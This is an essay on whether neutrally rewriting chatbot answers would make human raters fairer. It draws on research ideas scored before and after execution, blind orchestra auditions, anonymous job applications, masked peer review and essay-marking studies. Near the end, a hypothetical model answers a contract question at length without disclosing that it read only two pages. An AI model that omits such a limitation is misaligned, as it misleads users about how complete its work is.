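Research ideas can also be checked by carrying them out. In the first study of research ideas, reviewers had scored proposals that a language model had rewritten in one style. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had 43 researchers each carry out one idea, assigned at random within their preferred topics. Twenty-four of the ideas came from the AI system and 19 from people. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote short papers about their results. Fifty-eight reviewers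 scored the projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, as proposals | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' on all four measures. The AI ideas went from ahead to behind on all four, but with only 43 ideas, the final differences were not statistically significant.

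Raters can therefore favor the side that does no better, and perhaps worse, in practice, even when all the text is in a common style. On most measures, an idea's score as a proposal was only weakly related to its score after someone had carried it out. The AI system's prose probably doesn't explain its early lead, because rewriting had already given the proposals a similar style.

A simpler explanation is that reviewers of the proposals didn't know whether the ideas would work. One reviewer assumed when scoring that the experiments would succeed. Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results, and they noticed missing comparisons, heavy computing requirements and methods that barely improved on simple ones.

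Proposals can also contain attractive promises, which a faithful rewriter has to leave in the text. One AI proposal impressed a reviewer with its plan to have native speakers judge the results. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer counted this as a weakness. Similar changes happened in six of the AI projects and none of the human ones, though leaving those six out didn't alter the main findings.

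The comparison does not isolate the effect of style. No reviewers scored the original proposals, so it cannot show whether those scores would have predicted the results better or worse than scores of the rewritten ones. The reviewers, the texts and the available evidence also all changed between the two rounds. The final scores are better informed, but they are still opinions about a project's quality rather than objective measures of it.

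### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test could use questions with known answers from fields such as medicine, law and programming. Each question needs one right answer and one wrong one, preferably with a mistake that a model really made.

1. As in the test of how much style a rewriter removes, prepare a plain and a polished version of every answer and rewrite each one separately. In half the pairs, the right answer is the polished one. In the other half, the wrong answer is.
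2. Show each rater a question only once, in either original or neutral form, with the two answers in random order. Ask which answer is correct and how sure the rater is.
3. Recruit both experts in the subject and lay people, and give them the same amount of time.
4. Score every verdict against the original answer key. If the rewriter has corrected the wrong answer without anyone noticing, the resulting confusion then counts against rewriting, as it should.

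A third group could read the original answers with a warning to ignore style, to show whether rewriting works better than a plain instruction.

Existing data suggest roughly how many judgments the test would need. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes pairs of long factual answers, one of which was probably less accurate. People called a tie in 18% of their verdicts, and when they chose a winner, they picked the answer expected to be more accurate 76.83% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that rate from 76% to 70%, researchers would need about 860 judgments of the originals and 860 of the rewrites.

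They would need this many judgments for experts and for lay people, and for pairs in which style favors the right answer and pairs in which it favors the wrong one. That makes eight groups and about 6,900 judgments. Verdicts by the same rater or on the same question tend to be alike, so it would be wise to collect 50% more, or about 10,300. If each rater judged 20 pairs, this would take roughly 520 raters, half of them experts. The group with the warning would add 5,200 judgments.

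This study would be large but realistic. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' experiment typically spent about two minutes on each pair. At that rate, the 10,300 judgments would take about 340 hours, compared with the 242 hours the lawyers spent on comparisons and scoring combined.

The experiment sets how often style favors the right answer, so the researchers would also need a sample of ordinary pairs to measure how often this happens in practice. Suppose rewriting raised accuracy by 12 percentage points when style favored the wrong answer and lowered it by 6 points when style favored the right one. Rewriting would then improve overall accuracy only if style favored the wrong answer in more than a third of the pairs raters actually see.

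## What hiding presentation or identity did in auditions, hiring, peer review and essay marking

Neutral rewriting still lacks a direct test, but orchestras, employers, journals and exam boards have hidden information from judges for decades, and researchers have measured the results. The procedures differ in how much of the original work reaches the judge:

| Procedure | What judges don't see | What they still judge | Does the work change? |
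|---|---|---|---|
| Screen at an audition | The player | The sound of the playing | No |
| Anonymous job application | Name and other identifying details | Qualifications and experience | Only the identifying details go |
| Masked peer review | The authors' names | The whole paper | No |
| Retyping an essay | The handwriting | Every word | Only its appearance |
| Neutral rewriting | The original wording, length and format | A new text that should have the same content | Yes |

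Screens and masked names hide who produced the work. Retyping an essay comes closest to neutral rewriting because it changes how the work looks, but it keeps all the writer's words.

### Screens at orchestra auditions

Until the 1970s, music directors handpicked most of the players in leading American orchestras, largely from the male students of a few teachers. Most of these orchestras then began to advertise openings widely and to put a screen between the player and the jury, at least in the first round. *Orchestrating Impartiality* (Goldin and Rouse, 2000) describes the screen as a heavy cloth or a kind of room divider. Each candidate has a number, and only the personnel manager knows which name goes with it. Some orchestras roll out a carpet to muffle footsteps, which could reveal a candidate's sex. Without a carpet, the manager may ask a woman to take off her shoes and make the footsteps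 himself.

Goldin and Rouse collected the audition records of eight major orchestras from the late 1950s to 1995, covering 7,065 musicians and 588 rounds. In the simplest comparison, women's success rate was 2.2 percentage points below men's in auditions that used a screen throughout to hide the players, and 0.6 points above men's in all other auditions. They suggest that screens encouraged more women to audition, including weaker players, but they could not confirm this from their data.

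To allow for differences in ability, they looked at musicians who had auditioned both with and without a screen. The table shows how often these musicians got through each kind of round. It leaves out preliminaries followed by a semifinal, because only three of those took place without a screen.

| Round | Women, screen | Women, no screen | Men, screen | Men, no screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary, with no semifinal to follow | 28.6% | 19.3% | 20.2% | 22.5% |
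| Semifinal | 38.5% | 56.8% | 36.8% | 29.5% |
| Final | 23.5% | 8.7% | 0% | 13.3% |

Women did better behind the screen in preliminaries and finals, but worse in semifinals. One explanation Goldin and Rouse offer is that committees wanted more women in the final and could favor them in the semifinal only if they could see who was playing. If so, the screen removed a bias against women in the preliminaries and finals, and a bias in their favor in the semifinals.

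The numbers for finals are tiny. Women won four of 17 final performances behind a screen and two of 23 without one.

### The criticism, and newer data from France

The study became famous for concluding that the screen made women 50% more likely to advance from certain preliminary rounds and several times more likely to win a final. The Jakarta Post's *Can blind auditions help women succeed* (2019) reports that the Columbia University statistician Andrew Gelman wrote that he could not work out where the 50% came from. Goldin replied that it came from cases involving the same people. The figure matches the first row of the table, where 28.6 is 1.48 times 19.3.

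The more serious problem is that the estimates are uncertain. After adjusting for the year and several other factors, Goldin and Rouse estimated that the screen improved a woman's chances relative to a man's by 11 percentage points in preliminaries and 33 points in finals. Their standard errors give 95% ranges of about −2 to 24 points for preliminaries and −2 to 69 for finals, both of which just include zero. Over all auditions, the estimated gain in the chance of getting the job was about one point, with a slightly larger standard error.

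A blog post, *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination*, points out that only one p-value in the main analysis of the rounds, 0.042, falls below the usual threshold of 0.05. Correcting for the eight tests run raises it to about 0.33. That test was also for a slightly different question, whether women did better in finals with a screen than without one, regardless of how men did.

Goldin and Rouse acknowledged the large standard errors and the contrary result for semifinals, but argued that the evidence as a whole supported their conclusion. Some of that evidence comes from public rosters of 11 orchestras, which list 1,128 new members between 1970 and 1996. Using a screen raised the estimated chance that a new member was a woman by 7.5 percentage points, though this estimate is also imprecise. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that screens helped women, but poor evidence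 of how much. Outsiders can't rerun the main analysis because the audition records are confidential.

Fang and O’Flaherty (2020), in *Orchestrating Even More Impartiality*, found that major orchestras also hired more Asian musicians after introducing blind auditions. Parodi, Périvier and colleagues (2024), in *Orchestrating Equality of Opportunities*, built a dataset from 322 competitions at 13 French orchestras between 2001 and 2021. They analyzed 1,339 performances from later rounds, choosing one at random for each musician.

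In France, the screen's effect depended on the share of women among an instrument's orchestra players. By the study's coefficients, when that share was 10%, a woman's odds of passing a round were about 1.5 times a man's with a screen, but only about half a man's when the jury could see the players. When the share was 75%, her odds were about half a man's with a screen and twice his without one. The screen made little difference on instruments with a more even balance, and an average over all instruments would have hidden most of this variation.

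The combined effect of sex, screen and instrument was statistically significant at the 1% level, so this is stronger evidence of biased juries than the American study provides. Parodi and colleagues argue that a woman who has persisted with the trombone through years of training is likely to be unusually good, and that a jury watching her underrates her. Their argument depends on the assumptions that a jury behind a screen can't tell a player's sex and always judges quality correctly. The first is plausible, but a test of accuracy would have to establish the second, and auditions have no independent measure of quality to test it against.

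### Anonymous job applications

Job applications can be anonymized by removing the candidate's name and other identifying details and leaving the qualifications and work history. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) evaluated an experiment with this approach by the French public employment service. Hiring firms could choose whether to take part, and the service randomly assigned those that did to receive either ordinary or anonymous résumés. Contrary to the intended effect, the firms that received anonymous résumés were less likely to interview and hire minority candidates.

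Behaghel and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that the firms had volunteered. An employer willing to try anonymous résumés may already have been treating minority candidates well, and hiding candidates' identities would have prevented that. Random assignment makes the comparison between participating firms fair, but it can't show what would happen at firms that refused to take part, which may include those that discriminate most.

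The second explanation is that recruiters may read a weak point in a résumé more leniently if they know that the candidate belongs to a minority. Removing names can then make decisions worse. Suppose several applicants have a two-year gap in their work history. Of the majority candidates with this gap, 30% would do the job well, compared with 50% of the minority candidates, because more of the minority candidates have the gap only because other employers unfairly rejected them. A recruiter who knows these figures interviews anyone with at least a 40% chance of doing well, so the minority candidates get interviews.

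Now hide the names. If one in five of the applicants with a gap belongs to a minority, the recruiter can only use the average:

0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 30% = 34%

Nobody with a gap gets an interview. The recruiter treats all of them alike, and misses the candidates who were worth seeing.

Results in Sweden were more favorable. Åslund and Nordström Skans (2007), in *Do anonymous job application procedures level the playing field?*, studied Gothenburg, where parts of the local administration used anonymous applications. They compared changes over time in those parts with changes elsewhere, using detailed controls for qualifications. Anonymity made both women and applicants of non-Western origin more likely to get an interview, but only women became more likely to get a job offer.

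The interview may have undone the gain, since it shows the employer what the application hid. Eurofound, the European Union's agency for research on working life, cautions that the data are too uncertain to establish that this happened. The Gothenburg trial was also not randomized, so the offices that adopted the procedure could have differed from the others in ways the researchers didn't measure.

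Radboud University describes a Dutch study that found a larger change. At first, applicants without a migration background were twice as likely to get an interview as those with one, and three times as likely as applicants of Turkish, Moroccan, Surinamese or Antillean background. After anonymous applications began in 2016 and standardized online forms followed, applicants without a migration background were only 1 to 1.5 times as likely to get an interview.

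The forms are especially relevant here because, besides hiding names, they make everyone present the same information in the same order, much like the template that Si and colleagues gave to the writers of research proposals. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the forms from that of anonymity, or from anything else that changed in those years.

*Anonymous job applications in Europe* (Krause, Rinne and Zimmermann, 2012) discusses field experiments from several countries, including Sweden, France and the Netherlands. A later summary of such experiments, IZA World of Labor's *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination*, concludes that anonymity can make access to jobs more equal but can't prevent every form of discrimination. The effect depends largely on how employers had been using the hidden information. Hiding a name helps candidates whom employers were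 marking down for it and harms those whom employers were judging more leniently because of it.

### Names on papers under review

In single-blind peer review, reviewers know who wrote a paper. In double-blind review, the journal or conference removes the authors' names, but reviewers still read the full text, including its methods, writing style and references.

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested how much an author's name affects peer review, using a real manuscript by two authors of very different standing. Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, had more than 54,000 citations, while Sabiou Inoua, his former doctoral student, had 42. The team submitted the manuscript to a finance journal and showed reviewers only Smith's name, only Inoua's name or no name. According to the news report *Reviewers award higher marks when a paper’s author is famous*,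 821 researchers agreed to review it.

| Author shown | Reviewers who recommended rejection |
|---|---|
| Smith, the Nobel laureate | 23% |
| Nobody | 48% |
| Inoua, the young researcher | 65% |

Since the paper was the same in every case, its quality can't explain the differences. The laureate's name helped and the unknown name hurt, compared with no name. However, the experiment used only one paper and an extreme pair of authors, a Nobel laureate and a researcher with almost no citations. A typical name probably has a much smaller effect.

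These figures also show that a fairer verdict isn't necessarily more reliable. Two randomly chosen reviewers who saw no name would have disagreed about rejecting the paper 50% of the time, as often as two coin tosses differ, compared with 35% for two who saw Smith's name. The name made reviewers more consistent but added no information about the manuscript. Hiding it removed an unfair advantage but left the result heavily dependent on who reviewed the paper. The experiment doesn't establish whether the paper deserved rejection.

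Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin ran a broader trial at WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining. They randomly divided the reviewers into a group that saw authors' names and a group that didn't, and assigned every paper to two reviewers from each group. They concluded that seeing the names biased reviewers in favor of prominent authors and institutions.

*On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* praises this experiment but criticizes its statistical test, which can indicate a bias that isn't there when the relevant variables are correlated. Suppose, for example, that famous authors write better papers on average, and that analysts estimate each paper's quality from two masked reviews. Two reviews give only a rough estimate, so an author's fame will still predict some of the quality that the estimate missed. Reviewers who see the names but ignore fame and judge quality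 perfectly will then seem to favor famous authors. Huber and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the paper the same.

Masking also works only if reviewers can't guess the author. Goldin and Rouse remark that academics can often tell who wrote a double-blind paper from its distinctive style, methodology and citations. They contrast this with auditions, where candidates play set excerpts for five to ten minutes and have little room to show individuality. The musicians and personnel managers they spoke to said jury members who try to guess who is playing are usually wrong.

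Incomplete masking can also let a famous author keep part of the advantage that masking was meant to remove. Suppose a third of reviewers recognize a famous author's work and none recognize a newcomer's. If a guessed name has the same effect as a printed one, the figures from Huber and colleagues imply that about 40% of reviewers would reject the famous author's masked paper, while 48% would reject an equally good one by the newcomer.

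A chatbot's answer is more like an academic paper than an orchestral excerpt because the model chooses what to include and in what order, and those choices can reveal the source even after rewriting. If raters recognize one well-known model more easily than its rivals, any loyalty to it or dislike of it can still affect their votes.

### The same essay, handwritten and typed

Essay marking provides the best evidence about presentation itself. When exam boards began to accept essays written on computers, they needed to know whether markers would treat them like handwritten ones. Farnum, Fowles and colleagues (1992) investigated this in *Will They Think Less of My Handwritten Essay* for the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American testing organization. Each student in their sample had written one essay by hand and another on a word processor. Markers scored handwritten and typed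 versions of the same essays, mixed together.

The handwritten versions scored higher, although the title suggests a fear that handwriting would count against students. When the study appeared in a journal two years later, with Donald Powers as first author, Education Week (1994) reported that neatness may not count for much. Later studies also found an advantage for handwriting. In *Effects of Mode of Presentation on Essay Scores*, Powers and Farnum (1997) found that the advantage was slight, and that it made no difference whether markers read the essays on paper or on a screen. Russell and Tao, in *The Influence of Computer-Print on Rater Scores*, presented the same essays in four formats, and the handwritten ones scored significantly higher than the printed ones.

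Interviews with markers suggest some reasons why typed essays score lower than handwritten ones. Markers expect more of a text that looks finished, and some sympathize with the effort they see in a student's handwriting. Typed text also takes up less space, so the same essay looks shorter. Wider line spacing reduced the difference in the ETS study, but a later replication did not find a consistent benefit. The ETS researchers also found that training could partly correct markers' expectations, which gives some support to instructing the people who rate chatbot answers instead of rewriting the answers.

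Typed text doesn't always score lower than handwriting. In a large school writing assessment, highly trained markers scored typed versions about 0.1 scale points higher than handwritten versions with identical wording. The typed versions scored higher on content as well as style. The effect is small, but it shows that appearance can affect judgments of content even when markers score content separately.

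In *The effect of variations in handwriting and print on evaluation*, Klein asked 53 teachers to mark compositions that impartial experts had already given 80%. The versions differed in legibility, writing tool, and decoration such as color and underlining. These features biased the teachers' marks, and the biases added up when an essay had several of them. Graham, Harris and Hebert (2011) devote a whole article, *It Is More Than Just the Message*, to research on such presentation effects.

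Retyping every essay would keep markers' format preferences from favoring some students over others. It is also much less risky than rewriting. A typist who changes "recieve" to "receive" improves the essay, but a checker can find the change by comparing the two versions letter by letter. That check doesn't work on a paraphrase, because nearly every sentence is supposed to be different.

Stripping the formatting from a chatbot's answer without changing its words is like retyping a handwritten essay. Both change only the appearance, so a confident tone or extra length can still impress the rater or marker.

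### Hiding the author and changing the work

Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, much as a screen hides musicians at an audition. The evidence from orchestras and journals supports that practice, but it is much less informative about neutral rewriting, which also changes the wording of the answers. The equivalent in an audition would be to transcribe each candidate's performance and have one hired violinist play all the transcriptions to the jury. The jury could still compare the candidates' notes and tempos, but not their tone, because they would hear only the hired violinist's.

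An audition screen leaves the jury everything it needs to assess the playing, but rewriting an answer can make its content easier or harder to judge. Hiding an identity can sometimes do this too. In the French résumés, the text about a gap in a candidate's work history was the same with or without a name, but recruiters needed the name to interpret it.

A rewriter can remove the same kind of context from a chatbot's answer. Suppose a user uploads a contract and asks whether they can cancel it early. One model gives a short, careful answer that begins, "I could only open the first two pages, so check the rest for a cancellation clause." Another model, which read the same two pages, gives a longer answer without mentioning the problem. If the rewriter cuts the first model's warning as chatty preamble, the more honest answer just looks thin. A rule against dropping hedges should prevent this,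 but only if the rewriter recognizes the warning as a hedge.

The precedents also don't show whether judges became more accurate. Goldin and Rouse counted the women who advanced, and the hiring studies counted interviews and jobs. A smaller gap between groups can mean that judges have stopped penalizing good candidates, as Parodi and colleagues argue. But an employer could also close the gap by choosing candidates at random, without considering their qualifications.

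Measuring accuracy would require a later record of quality, and in these fields that record may have the same bias as the original decision. An orchestra could ask colleagues to rate new players after a year, but the colleagues would know each player's sex. A journal could count a paper's citations, but a laureate's name may attract citations too. Evaluators of chatbots have an advantage, at least for factual questions, because the answer key doesn't depend on who wrote the answer.
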